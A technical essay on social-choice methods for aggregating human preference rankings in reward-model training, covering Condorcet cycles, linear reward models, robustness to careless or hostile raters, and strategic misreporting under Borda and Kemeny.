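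The drawback is that the fit no longer reflects how large each majority was. With equal sampling and a penalty, majority labels for the 100 raters give equally spaced scores. B leads A by exactly as much as A leads C, although 40 raters prefer A to B and none prefer C to A. Reinforcement learning then gives both differences equal weight. B's lead over A would be the same size if the split were 51 to 49, and would reverse if two of the 51 changed sides.

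### The claim that one rater per pair is enough

Ordinary training with a reward model seems to work well, even though Borda can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues argue that it works because usually only one rater judges each pair, since labels are expensive. Every label is then already 0 or 1, so the ordinary fit follows Copeland's rule without modification and puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

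The theorem is correct, but its Condorcet winner is defined by the collected labels. With one rater per pair, each "majority" is one person's opinion, and another rater might have given the opposite label. Suppose a large population has the same 60–40 split between BAC and ACB, and the developer draws a new rater for each pair. B wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. A always beats C and has a 40 percent chance of beating B, so it wins both its comparisons with probability 40 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal.

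| Labelling plan | B first | A first | All tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different rater for each pair | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| A different panel of five for each pair, majority label | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| One rater for all three pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| The same panel of five for all three pairs, majority label | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Under the theorem's plan, the population's Condorcet winner comes first about a third of the time, less often than A does. In the tied cases, A and C get the same score although everyone prefers A to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure by showing that one label per pair doesn't guarantee respect for unanimous preferences.

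It also matters whether one person labels all the pairs for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues base their assumption partly on OpenAI's account of its training method, in which a rater sees four to nine responses to a prompt and ranks them. If a single rater ranks them all, the comparisons can't form a cycle, and the fit reproduces that rater's order. The fitted order would then be ACB for forty percent of prompts like this one.

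I think the most serious difficulty is that a real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts instead of giving each prompt its own free set of scores. If a thousand prompts are so similar that the model treats them alike, and each has one label per pair, the model has about 600 labels for B over A and 400 for A over B. The fit averages these labels as if 1,000 raters had judged one prompt, which again gives the Borda ranking, with A first. The model can avoid this averaging only by memorising individual prompts, but then it reproduces the random draws in the table, so in either case it doesn't follow the majority of the population.

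Xiao and colleagues call the one-rater guarantee largely incidental and recommend explicit majority labels when a developer has several raters per pair. This advice is sound if the developer wants the majority's choice and can afford enough raters to identify it.

### Majority cycles that no scores can reproduce

A reward model's scores put responses in an order, so no reward model can agree with every majority in a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when no pair ties, cycles are the only obstacle. Without a cycle, the majorities form an order, and any scores that decrease down that order agree with every majority. Checking for cycles only requires looking at groups of three responses, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

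The reward model still returns an order when the majority preferences form a cycle. In Condorcet's example with 60 raters, a, b and c win 58, 69 and 53 comparisons respectively, so with equal sampling the fitted order is bac. This order contradicts two of the three majorities, while the Kemeny ranking, bca, contradicts one.

If raters rank responses at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three raters and three responses, there are 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, which is 1 in 18. If the same raters rank n responses, we can divide the responses into separate groups of three, each with an independent 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The probability of no cycle is therefore at most (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is at least about 16 percent with nine responses and more than 99 percent with 300.

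The paper proves that cycles become near certain in this way for any fixed number of raters, provided there are at least three. It extends the result to the Luce model, in which a rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to each response's weight, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights can differ if they stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows. The paper concludes that models trained on reward scores will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

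That conclusion is too strong. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers x to y is the weight of x divided by the combined weight of x and y, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A reward model can represent the population perfectly, and the population has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from small panels. When hundreds of responses have weights within fixed limits, many of them must be almost equally popular, and a handful of raters will order some of those inconsistently by chance. These cycles are real if the panel is the whole group whose preferences matter, but if the panel is a sample of users, they are sampling error, which hiring more raters removes.

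The Luce model may also describe poorly raters who disagree for lasting reasons, because it treats all raters as draws from a single distribution and has no groups like the 60 and the 40. Groups can produce cycles that persist however many raters there are, as when three equal groups report ABC, BCA and CAB. Groups can also prevent cycles. If raters report only BAC and ACB, in unequal shares, the majority on every pair agrees with the larger group's ranking, so there is no cycle.

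Measurements of how often cycles occur would help more than either model, but they are scarce. The paper simulates profiles over three responses by drawing the shares of the six rankings at random, and finds cycles in about 6 percent of them. It also cites a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but it doesn't measure their frequency among people who rate model responses. Simply counting cycles in the labels would overstate the rate, since 24 percent of label sets in the one-rater table above contain a cycle although the population has none. A fair measurement needs the same raters to rank all the responses, and a bootstrap over raters to check whether each cycle persists.

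A cycle in majority preferences, even a well-measured one, matters only if the developer wants to reproduce those majorities. If the goal is to rank by average win rate, bac is the correct ranking in Condorcet's example. A developer who wants to reproduce majorities can train on pairwise preferences without fitting scores, as Nash learning does, or accept scores that contradict at least one majority.

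### When responses have to share features

Everything so far about the Borda order assumes that each response can have any score. Ge and colleagues drop this assumption. They represent each response as a list of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every response. A reward model works this way when the developer freezes its lower layers and fits only the final one. There may then be orders that no choice of weights produces.

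They prove that fitting such a model can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Their construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. Here is a version with numbers:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| P′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| Q′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Sixty raters rank the six items P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R, from best to worst, and the other forty rank them R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. All 100 put R′ above R, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight close to zero, so R′ scores slightly lower than R.

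In twelve of the fifteen pairs, the two responses come from different groups (the Ps, the Qs and the Rs), and these comparisons determine the weights. Most raters favour the Ps, which have the most of the first feature, so its weight is positive. R′ has slightly less of that feature than R, so the unanimous preference for R′ pulls the weights the other way, but the pull is tiny because the two responses have such similar features. Weights of 1 and 4 would reproduce the 60 raters' order exactly, and that order agrees with every majority and every unanimous preference, but other weights give a lower loss.

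Switching to another standard loss doesn't solve the problem. The theorem covers every convex loss that never falls as the error grows, including the hinge, exponential and Bradley–Terry losses, as long as a correct order can have a lower loss than a tie. Penalizing large weights doesn't fix the example either. When the penalty is very strong, the two weights settle in a ratio of 2 to 1, and R′ still scores below R.

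In the example, R leads R′ by less than 0.003, which would barely affect reinforcement learning, and the proof relies on making the copies almost identical. The theorem doesn't show how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences, or by how much. The dangerous case would be two responses that the model can barely distinguish but that differ in something everyone cares about, such as one wrong digit in a drug dose.

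The problem also can't arise with only three responses. If some weights produce BAC and others produce ACB, the features are varied enough to produce all six orders, and the fit for the 100 raters again gives the Borda ranking. Real reward models share their weights across every prompt in the dataset, so having thousands of features and only a few responses per prompt may not rule the problem out. Training the lower layers too should loosen the restriction, since the model can then learn features that separate R from R′, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

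### Repairs for linear reward models

Ge and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to majority labels finds an order that agrees with every majority if some weights can produce one. But they also prove that no rule that uses only majorities can always respect unanimous preferences in this setting. Sometimes no weights can satisfy all the majorities, so the rule has to contradict at least one. It may contradict a unanimous one, because majority labels don't distinguish 51 to 49 from 100 to 0.

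Their own solution builds the order from the top. It first lists all unanimous preferences as constraints. For first place, it considers the responses that some choice of weights can rank first without breaking a constraint, and picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues to the bottom.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It tests whether any weights score x at least one point above y for every pair in which x is already ranked above y. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. The procedure can always start, because every rater's ranking satisfies all the unanimous preferences and, by assumption, some choice of weights produces that ranking.

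The rule guarantees that unanimous preferences hold, that an achievable majority order wins, and that a response which most raters put first comes first. Moving the winner up in someone's ranking also never makes it lose. But the rule lacks Kemeny's distinctive property, that if two panels each produce the same order, the combined panel produces it too. Restricting Kemeny to achievable orders preserves this property but allows it to contradict a unanimous preference. If the developer forces it to respect unanimity, it loses the property.

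A simpler option is to keep the Bradley–Terry loss and add the unanimous preferences as constraints on the weights. In the example, R′ would then have to score above R. The problem remains convex, so standard solvers can handle it. The fit still wouldn't necessarily follow majorities, but a developer who wants average win rates may not mind.

Both repairs need more information than a typical preference dataset contains. Ge and colleagues note that their rule doesn't require complete rankings, only the direction of each majority and a list of the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from a sample. Majorities are reasonably easy to estimate this way, but unanimity is much harder because a sample of five raters will often agree when the population doesn't. Conversely, one careless rater out of 100 who puts R above R′ is enough to break unanimity and remove the constraint.

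## Limiting the influence of careless and corrupted rankings

So far, all 100 raters have meant what they reported. A real panel will include some people who don't read the responses and some who favour responses for irrelevant reasons, such as length. It may also include a few who want to spoil the result.

### Random, biased and hostile rankings

A rater who clicks through without reading submits a random ranking. Suppose a share c of raters do this, and a share p of the others prefer B to A. The expected share for B over A is then

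(1 − c)p + c/2

so B's lead over an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − c but never changes sign. With 30 percent random raters, 60–40 becomes 57–43. Every other margin shrinks by the same factor, so Kemeny, Borda and Copeland all keep their order if the panel is large enough. The number of raters needed for a given chance of error grows with 1/(1 − c)², which is about 2 at 30 percent. The cautious figure of 150 raters for a 60–40 split therefore becomes about 306.

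This assumes that carelessness is equally common in both groups. If half of the 40 stop reading and all of the 60 keep reading, B's expected share against A rises from 60 to 70 percent.

Biased raters shift the target even when a developer hires a large panel. Suppose some raters prefer longer answers, and A is the longest and C the shortest, so they report ABC. Once these raters make up more than a sixth of the panel, the expected majority prefers A to B, and enlarging the panel makes that majority more certain. Shuffling the positions of the responses turns a habit of favouring the one on the left into random error, but it doesn't correct a preference for length.

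Model raters can share biases too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models score social media comments on a hate speech questionnaire that about 11,000 people had already used. They fitted a Rasch model, which splits each score into contributions from the comment, the question and the rater's severity. The models differed systematically from people in severity and in sensitivity to question order and to the identity group a comment targeted. A difference in severity wouldn't affect a ranking, because it shifts all of a rater's scores equally, but a reaction to the identity group could. Measuring agreement didn't reveal these problems. On the question about violence, the models agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), even though the steps between the answer options were out of order.

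A hostile rater submits whatever ranking does the most damage, perhaps after seeing everyone else's rankings and coordinating with other raters. (The next section covers raters who misreport to get a result they prefer.) Since a hostile ranking can take any form, a developer needs to know how many hostile rankings would change the result.

### How many rankings it takes to move the consensus

For ordinary numbers, statisticians measure robustness by the *breakdown point*, the share of data an attacker must corrupt to push an estimate arbitrarily far. A ranking can only move so far, so Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use a *breakdown function*, which gives the smallest contamination that moves the consensus by a chosen distance:

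ε*(δ) = the smallest ε for which some q within ε of p gives d(T(p), T(q)) ≥ δ

Here p is the original profile, q the corrupted one, T the rule, and d the fraction of pairs on which two rankings disagree. "Within ε" means the attacker replaces at most a fraction ε of the rankings.

The function is easy to work out by hand for the running example. Under Kemeny, changing 11 rankings from BAC to ACB puts A first and also puts C above B, so the whole consensus becomes ACB. Under Borda, putting B first requires changing seven rankings from ACB to BAC, but only six from ACB to BCA, because BCA also puts A last.

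| Pairs reversed | Replacements under Kemeny (from BAC) | Replacements under Borda (from ABC) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 11 | 6 |
| At least two | 11 | 34 |
| All three | 51 | 34 |

Changing first place takes fewer replacements under Borda than under Kemeny, but reversing a second pair takes three times as many. A full reversal again takes fewer under Borda. It requires 34 CBA rankings, 27 in place of BAC and 7 in place of ACB, which leave C with 101 points, B with 100 and A with 99. Kemeny requires more because it does not place C directly above A until a majority of the rankings put C above A.

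Goibert and colleagues likewise find that no distance makes the consensus more robust than another does in every case. They compare Kemeny, Borda and the footrule median, which minimises the total number of places that responses move. Their plot shows only guaranteed lower limits for Borda and the footrule median, which is weaker evidence than an exact comparison, but the table above shows that the conclusion can hold exactly. In their example with four responses, contamination of less than 5 percent reverses more than half the pairs in the Kemeny ranking.

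The attack behind that figure replaces rankings that match the consensus with its exact reverse, which shifts the margin of every pair. Its effect depends on how large those margins are. If all orders are almost equally common, replacing a tiny share of the rankings reverses the whole consensus. If nearly everyone reports the same order, an attacker needs close to half the panel. If raters split almost evenly between two orders that differ only in one pair of neighbours, reversing that pair takes few replacements, but any larger change takes many. People who post fake product reviews exploit this, because a few reviews are enough to put a product above its closest rivals.

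### Borda and Copeland under attack

Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, measured breakdown in simulations. Honest raters followed a Mallows model with a φ of 0.6, and corrupted ones reported the true order backwards. At each level of contamination, they ran 1,000 trials and noted whether any trial moved the ranking by at least one pair. The raters pooled their rankings over a simulated network without a central computer, which adds some error of its own. These are the lowest levels that did so:

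| Responses | Borda, 250 raters | Copeland, 250 raters | Borda, 500 raters | Copeland, 500 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 8.3% |

Neither method is clearly more robust. Copeland looks more robust with 250 raters and Borda with 500, but the tested levels were nearly two percentage points apart, and the worst of 1,000 trials is a noisy statistic. With 100 raters, every figure was 1 percent, the lowest level tested, probably because a panel that small will sometimes contain a near-tie by chance.

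A short calculation gives the limit for a very large panel. Honest raters order two neighbours correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), so if a share ε of the panel is hostile, the correct order gets (1 − ε)/(1 + φ) of the votes. That is a majority as long as ε is below (1 − φ)/2, or 20 percent at a φ of 0.6. Below this limit every majority is correct, so Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs all return the true order. (The limit is 12.5 percent if the attackers can choose whose rankings to replace.)

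In a second experiment, Le Caillec and colleagues pooled 100 rankings of eight responses centrally, with a φ of 0.5 and 30 percent contamination. They counted how many of the 28 pairs each rule got wrong, on average:

| Rule | 30% random rankings | 30% from a reversed centre |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Footrule | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Kemeny and Copeland do best in both columns, but the hostile column probably describes a milder attack than the paper says. The paper describes the hostile rankings as exact reversals. At a φ of 0.5, Kemeny can tolerate exact reversals only up to 25 percent of the rankings, so 30 percent should make it misorder about four pairs. The reported average of 0.58 is almost exactly what we would expect if the hostile rankings scattered around the reversed order as loosely as the honest ones did around the true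 order.

The same experiment tests a fast repair called *local Kemenization*, which swaps neighbours in the consensus whenever a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pair remains. This brought the Borda and Copeland orders to, or very close to, the minimum total Kendall distance. In the running example, it would turn Borda's ABC into BAC. A developer who chose Borda because average rank was the estimand shouldn't use local Kemenization, because the swaps change what the result estimates.

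### Merging near-ties into buckets

Since attackers exploit near-ties, Goibert and colleagues propose not ranking those pairs. Their method outputs a *bucket ranking*, in which responses in the same bucket are tied. It starts from the Kemeny ranking and merges neighbouring buckets as long as every pair inside a merged bucket is within a threshold θ of an even split.

Near ties aren't transitive, so the order of merging matters. In one of their examples, the Kemeny ranking is ABCD, with 52 percent preferring B to C, 51 percent C to D, and 70 percent B to D. With a threshold θ of two points, either B and C or C and D can share a bucket, but B, C and D can't all share one. Merging the closest pair first always joins C and D, so it can never produce the ranking that joins only B and C. Their *Downward Merge* instead picks the most lopsided merger that the threshold allows, here B with C, so it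 can reach more of the possible bucket rankings as θ varies.

In tests with four responses, the method made the consensus much harder to break on profiles with near-ties and on randomly generated ones, with a negligible increase in average distance to the raters' rankings. It made no difference when raters were almost unanimous or almost random. With θ at its maximum of 0.5, the method ties all responses, so the result can't be broken but is also useless. The robustness measure in these tests also favours bucket rankings because it counts breaking a tie as no damage, although a developer who trains on the output would notice the difference between a tie and a strict ordering.

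With a threshold of 15 points, the 100 raters' consensus becomes A and B tied, above C. If the attackers replace 11 BAC rankings with ACB, the Kemeny ranking becomes ACB, and the method ties B with C, leaving A alone in first place. No pair has strictly reversed (that would take 26 replacements), but the target now puts A above B on a 51–49 vote. A can't join the tie between B and C because everyone ranks A above C.

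A simpler method is to train only on pairs with a majority above 65 percent. Both before and after the attack, the only such pair is A over C.

### Estimating a Mallows centre despite an attack

Bucket rankings protect close pairs from manipulation by leaving them tied. If the honest raters share one true order, it may be possible to remove the attackers' influence and keep the whole order.

The Kemeny ranking is a maximum-likelihood estimate if every rater's ranking is an honest draw from the Mallows model. A ranking that reverses the true order on every pair is the least likely to be honest, yet it counts as much as any other. Liu and Moitra point out that a single outlier can usually corrupt a maximum-likelihood estimate badly. The danger is smaller for short rankings than for measurements, because one ranking can shift each pairwise count by only one, whereas one absurd measurement can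 shift an average by any amount. But when rankings are long and φ is close to 1, the margins between neighbouring responses are thin throughout the ranking, and the same few hostile rankings can reverse many of them at once.

Their alternative borrows a technique called *spectral filtering*:

1. Write each ranking as a list of positions. For A, B and C in that order, BAC becomes (2, 1, 3). If every rater were honest, sorting responses by average position would give the true order.
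2. Work out how much honest lists should vary around their average under the Mallows model.
3. Look for a weighted combination of positions that varies much more than it should. A small group can move the average a long way only by sitting far from it, and this inflates the variance in that direction.
4. Remove or down-weight the rankings that lie furthest out in that direction, and repeat until the variance looks normal.

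The second step is difficult because the expected variation depends on the true order, which is unknown. Liu and Moitra start with a rough estimate of the order, use it to predict the variation, estimate the order again, and repeat. Each round cuts the error by a constant factor.

They measure error by squaring the number of places each response is out of position, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For contamination ε below 10 percent, the error is at most a constant times

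ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ)

This bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, so attackers can't do more total damage to a longer ranking. No method can do much better, because if two true orders are closer together than this bound, the rankings they generate are so alike that an attacker could disguise one as the other.

The result also limits how much colluding raters can change the order. If c of m raters collude, and c is at most a tenth of m, their effect is roughly proportional to c/m, apart from a logarithmic factor and ordinary sampling error. According to Liu and Moitra, earlier work by Mossel and colleagues covered coalitions of at most about √m raters. With 10,000 raters, the earlier work covers about 100 colluders and this result covers up to 1,000, although the earlier work made weaker assumptions about the honest raters.

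Few developers could apply this to a single prompt, because the theorem requires about (n/ε)² rankings of n responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. For five responses and 5 percent contamination, that is 10,000 rankings. The (1 − φ)/2 limit shows that plain majorities are enough anyway when rankings are short and raters are fairly accurate.

The guarantee also requires the honest raters to share one central order. Eight raters with a sincere but different view count as contamination, just as eight bots would. The 40 who report ACB are too many for the theorem to cover, but a filter would remove them first, because ACB, at (1, 3, 2), is one and a half times as far from the average positions, (1.6, 1.8, 2.6), as BAC is.

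### Trimming the least central rankings

*Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler way to remove outliers. It defines a ranking's *depth* as the largest possible distance between two rankings minus the ranking's average distance to those in the data. The deepest ranking is the consensus. The algorithm discards the shallowest rankings in batches until the pairwise majorities no longer contain a cycle.

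In one test, the researchers mixed 10,000 rankings of 12 items, drawn from a Mallows model with a φ of 0.9, with 2,000 rankings clustered around the opposite order. Trimming removed mainly rankings from the second group and brought the consensus much closer to the true order. In another test, they used people's rankings of images by number of dots, for which the correct order was known. Trimming still recovered that order after they corrupted a quarter of the rankings. They also prove that, under a condition on the cutoff, it takes more contamination to break Borda when shallow rankings are removed than when all rankings are kept.

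The algorithm stops trimming when the majorities contain no cycle, so it removes no rankings if hostile ones change the majorities without creating a cycle. For example, after the attack that replaces 11 BAC rankings, the majorities form the order ACB, and nothing is trimmed.

A fixed cutoff would close that gap by removing the minority. In the original profile, BAC has a depth of 2.2 and ACB a depth of 1.8, so a cutoff of 2 deletes all 40 ACB rankings and leaves a unanimous panel. Similarly, the paper's own example of outlier detection mixes 215 rankings around one centre with 35 around another and treats the 35 as abnormal, although the calculation doesn't test whether they are errors.

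### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A developer can use a rater's record across many prompts instead of judging each ranking separately. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to do this without knowing any right answers. Each rater gets a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability that the rater gives each label for each possible true label. An algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels from the votes and the current matrices, and updating each matrix by counting how often that rater matched the estimated labels.

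In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this to preference data with three labels: one response is better, the other is better, or they tie. They drop pairs whose estimated label is a tie. A rater's reliability is the average probability of giving the correct label. They weight each remaining pair in training according to how much its raters agree, with reliable raters counting for more. The adjustment is mild, with weights in their DPO version ranging from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

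They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters from MultiPref and 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with DPO and two related methods, and evaluated them on two benchmarks, one of which gives both a raw and a length-adjusted score. The method improved 32 of 36 scores over a baseline that weighted all raters equally, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 came from one training method, SimPO, which sometimes failed badly without the weights. With DPO on MultiPref, the Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, while the Qwen model's fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

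Most of the gain seems to come from the estimated labels. In the Llama run, the labels alone gave 45.4 percent, while the weights alone gave 42.5 percent, below the baseline. The estimated labels also produced many more ties, 29 percent of pairs on MultiPref instead of 12 percent, so dropping contested pairs may explain part of the improvement. Removing the pairs that raters had marked as least certain gave 45.2 percent. A more informative comparison would remove the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes.

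The reliability scores also have weaknesses. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the data as a stand-in for the rater's identity. On MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest scores had simply labelled very few pairs.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues say that this isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the algorithm still treats every disagreement with that preference as an error. Suppose many prompts divide the 100 raters in the same way. The most likely fit treats the 60 as always right. The 40 agree with the estimated truth only on A over C, one of the three pairs, so the fit gives them a reliability of one third.

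The votes that the 40 cast for A count as evidence for B, rather than just getting less weight. According to their confusion matrices, they choose A over B with probability 2/3 if B is better and 1/3 if A is better, so each of their votes for A doubles the estimated odds that B is better. That is the right way to treat a rater who has misread the scale and answers backwards, but here the votes are people's stated preferences. In the agreement measure that sets the training weights, the 60–40 split then counts as about 82–18.

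### Experts and non-experts around one centre

*Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (Collas and Irurozki, 2021) separates experts from non-experts without estimating a confusion matrix for each rater. The method assumes that both groups share one true order and that their rankings differ only in how widely they scatter around it. A non-expert's ranking would then tend to be further from everyone else's, so the method computes each ranking's average distance to all the others and uses those distances to divide the rankings into two clusters.

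Their proof requires non-experts to be, on average, more than twice as far from the true order as experts. In simulations with 40 experts and 60 non-experts, each reporting a top 10 out of 30 items, the method separated the groups dependably only when non-experts were about nine times as far away. At that ratio, it nearly always misclassified fewer than 10 percent of raters. Their *expert Borda* then ranks the top items using the experts alone and the remaining items using the whole panel. With 4 experts and 40 much noisier raters, it could recover the true order more accurately than plain Borda.

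In the running example, the clustering separates the two groups of raters perfectly but labels them wrongly. A BAC rater's average distance to the other 99 raters is 0.81 and an ACB rater's is 1.21, so the method classifies the 60 BAC raters as experts and the 40 ACB raters as non-experts.

Comparing the 40 raters with one another exposes the mistake. Two raters who rank three responses at random disagree on 1.5 of the three pairs on average, while any two of the 40 disagree on none. Anyone who uses filtering, trimming or weighting should check how well the rejected raters agree among themselves. Close agreement rules out carelessness, but it doesn't distinguish a sincere minority from a group of bots. For that, the developer needs other evidence, such as when the accounts were created or how the same raters answer unrelated questions.

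### Choosing a remedy

If most raters share a bias, all the methods above will treat the unbiased raters as outliers, so it is best to deal with bias when collecting the data. To reduce position bias, a developer can shuffle the order of the responses, which takes almost no effort. For length bias, they can compare responses of similar length, or vary which response in each pair is longer and check whether the majorities change.

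Questions with an obvious answer are a safer screen for careless raters than consistency filters, which can remove raters whose preferences are weak. Suppose each rater compares ten pairs with a clear answer and must get at least eight right. About 5.5 percent of random raters will pass, as will 99 percent of attentive raters who are right 95 percent of the time. A panel that began with 30 percent random raters ends up with about 2 percent. It then needs about 5 percent more raters than a clean panel, whereas without the screen it would need twice as many.

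Weighting raters by reliability suits tasks with checkable answers and raters who each judge many prompts. Even then, developers should estimate reliability from the questions with known answers, since measuring it by agreement with the majority penalises raters for holding minority views. They can also set negative weights to zero unless there is outside evidence that a rater has the scale backwards.

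Trimming is reasonable when a small group is suspected of an attack and the honest raters plausibly share one order. Computing the target with and without the trimmed rankings is worthwhile, because the trimming was unnecessary if the results agree. If they differ, someone should examine the removed rankings.

When nobody can tell which raters are unreliable, treating narrow majorities as ties is the better option. Replacing a share ε of the rankings changes the vote share for any pair by at most ε, so a developer who suspects up to 5 percent contamination can keep every majority above 55 percent and treat the rest as ties. The majority for B over A meets the threshold for 5 percent contamination but not for 12 percent. Borda needs a different threshold because replacing one ranking can change the gap between two responses by up to 2(m − 1) places, where m is the number of responses. A gap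 in average rank is therefore safe only if it exceeds 2(m − 1)ε, so A's lead of 0.2 over B is safe only while contamination stays below 5 percent.

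## Limiting the influence of strategic raters

A strategic rater, unlike a careless or hostile one, has a sincere ranking but reports a different one to bring the consensus closer to their sincere ranking. Closer here means a smaller Kendall distance, so the rater gains if the false report results in a consensus that reverses fewer of the pairs in their sincere ranking. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain this way, whatever the others report.

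### Burying a rival under Borda

Under Borda, the 60 raters who prefer BAC get ABC when everyone is honest. They can do better if some of them move A, B's only serious rival, to last place and report BCA:

| Raters who falsely report BCA | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 120 | 40 | ABC |
| 21 | 119 | 120 | 61 | BAC |
| 51 | 89 | 120 | 91 | BCA |

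With 21 false reports, the output matches the 60 raters' sincere ranking. The other 40 can't counter this, because they already give A the most points they can and B none. The main risk for the 60 is that too many of them lie. With 51 false reports, C finishes above A, although all 100 raters sincerely prefer A to C.

This example needs a group, and strategyproofness is defined for one rater at a time, but the example also implies that a single rater can gain. If the 21 raters switch one by one, A and B tie at 120 points after the twentieth switch. Depending on how the developer breaks the tie, the twentieth or the twenty-first switch changes the winner. By the same reasoning, a group of raters with identical sincere rankings can't gain under a strategyproof rule, because none of the individual switches would help them.

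Under Kemeny, neither group can gain by misreporting here. The 60 already get the ranking they want, BAC, and because they form a majority on every pair, it remains the consensus whatever the 40 report.

There is much more theory about strategic misreporting than evidence that raters do it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but they don't document a case. A paid rater who never uses the model has more reason to work fast than to manipulate the results. The motive is more plausible for volunteers who join because they care about the outcome, people consulted on a public policy document, or staff whose own product appears in some of the responses.

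### How one rater can manipulate Kemeny

Kemeny is no longer immune to manipulation once there are four responses. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with five raters, whose sincere rankings are abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny ranking is dabc, which reverses 13 of the raters' pairwise judgements, including four of the six in the fourth rater's ranking, bcda.

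If the fourth rater swaps b and c and reports cbda, Kemeny can return cdab, which reverses only three of that rater's sincere pairs. The lie works because the majorities form a cycle, so Kemeny has to overrule at least one of them. Every majority among the five raters is 3 to 2. With honest reports, Kemeny minimizes disagreement with the raters by overruling the majority for c over d. The false report turns the majority for b over c into one for c over b, and overruling the majority for a over c then creates no more disagreement than overruling the one for c over d. The fourth rater gives up b over c but gains c over d and c over a.

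The example depends on how the developer breaks ties. After the lie, acdb and dacb also reverse 13 judgements, and each reverses five of the fourth rater's pairs. If the developer breaks ties alphabetically, the output is acdb and the fourth rater ends up worse off for lying.

A second result from Lederer shows that no way of breaking ties would make Kemeny strategyproof. It covers every rule that returns the majority order whenever the majorities form one, including Kemeny and ranked pairs. The proof starts from a profile of nine raters and four responses whose majorities contain a cycle. Changing any one of five rankings removes the cycle, so the rule's output on each changed profile is known. If no rater can gain by making such a change, the output on the original profile must be within a known distance of each of those five rankings, and only the order adcb satisfies all five limits.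 The same argument on a second profile gives dcba. The two profiles differ only in the third rater's ranking. If that rater's true ranking is dbac, it is closer to dcba than to adcb, so the rater gains by misreporting.

The written proof covers four or more responses with nine or more raters, except for panels of 10, 12, 14 or 16. For four responses, a computer proof extends the result to any panel of three or more raters. OpenAssistant's ranked pairs method, with three rankings per reply, could therefore be manipulated on any prompt with four replies.

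With only three responses, Kemeny is strategyproof if the developer breaks ties suitably. A developer who expects strategic raters could therefore show them three responses per prompt. Splitting six responses into two groups of three and merging the results wouldn't preserve the guarantee, which applies only when the whole consensus ranking covers three responses.

### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that some less familiar rule avoids the problem. Lederer's main theorem rules this out for many panel sizes, using two modest requirements. *Anonymity* means that the result doesn't depend on who submitted which ranking. *Unanimity* is another name for Pareto optimality, which requires the consensus to respect every preference that all raters share. No rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof in either of these cases:

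- there are five or more responses and an even number of raters;
- there are four responses and the number of raters is a multiple of four.

A panel of 100 raters falls under the theorem whenever it ranks four or more responses.

A computer search confirmed the exceptions by finding rules that meet all three requirements for four responses and three or five raters. The earlier result implies that such rules must sometimes ignore a majority order. For five or more responses, the theorem extends to odd panels of three or more raters under a slightly stronger unanimity requirement, which says that the consensus must also rank x above y when all raters but one do. The common rules meet this requirement on large enough panels.

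Lederer proved the theorem largely by computer. For two raters and five responses there are 14,400 profiles, and a rule assigns one of 120 orders to each. The program encodes the three requirements as a logical formula with about 228,000 true-or-false variables and 59 million clauses, and a solver shows in under a minute that no assignment satisfies it. The same method shows that no rule meets the requirements for four raters and four responses. Two short arguments extend these results to larger cases, because a suitable rule for a larger case would also give one for the smaller case. If the larger case has more responses, a developer could add dummy responses at the bottom of every ranking, apply the rule and delete the dummies from the result. If it has a multiple of the raters, the developer could copy each ranking the required number of times before applying the rule.

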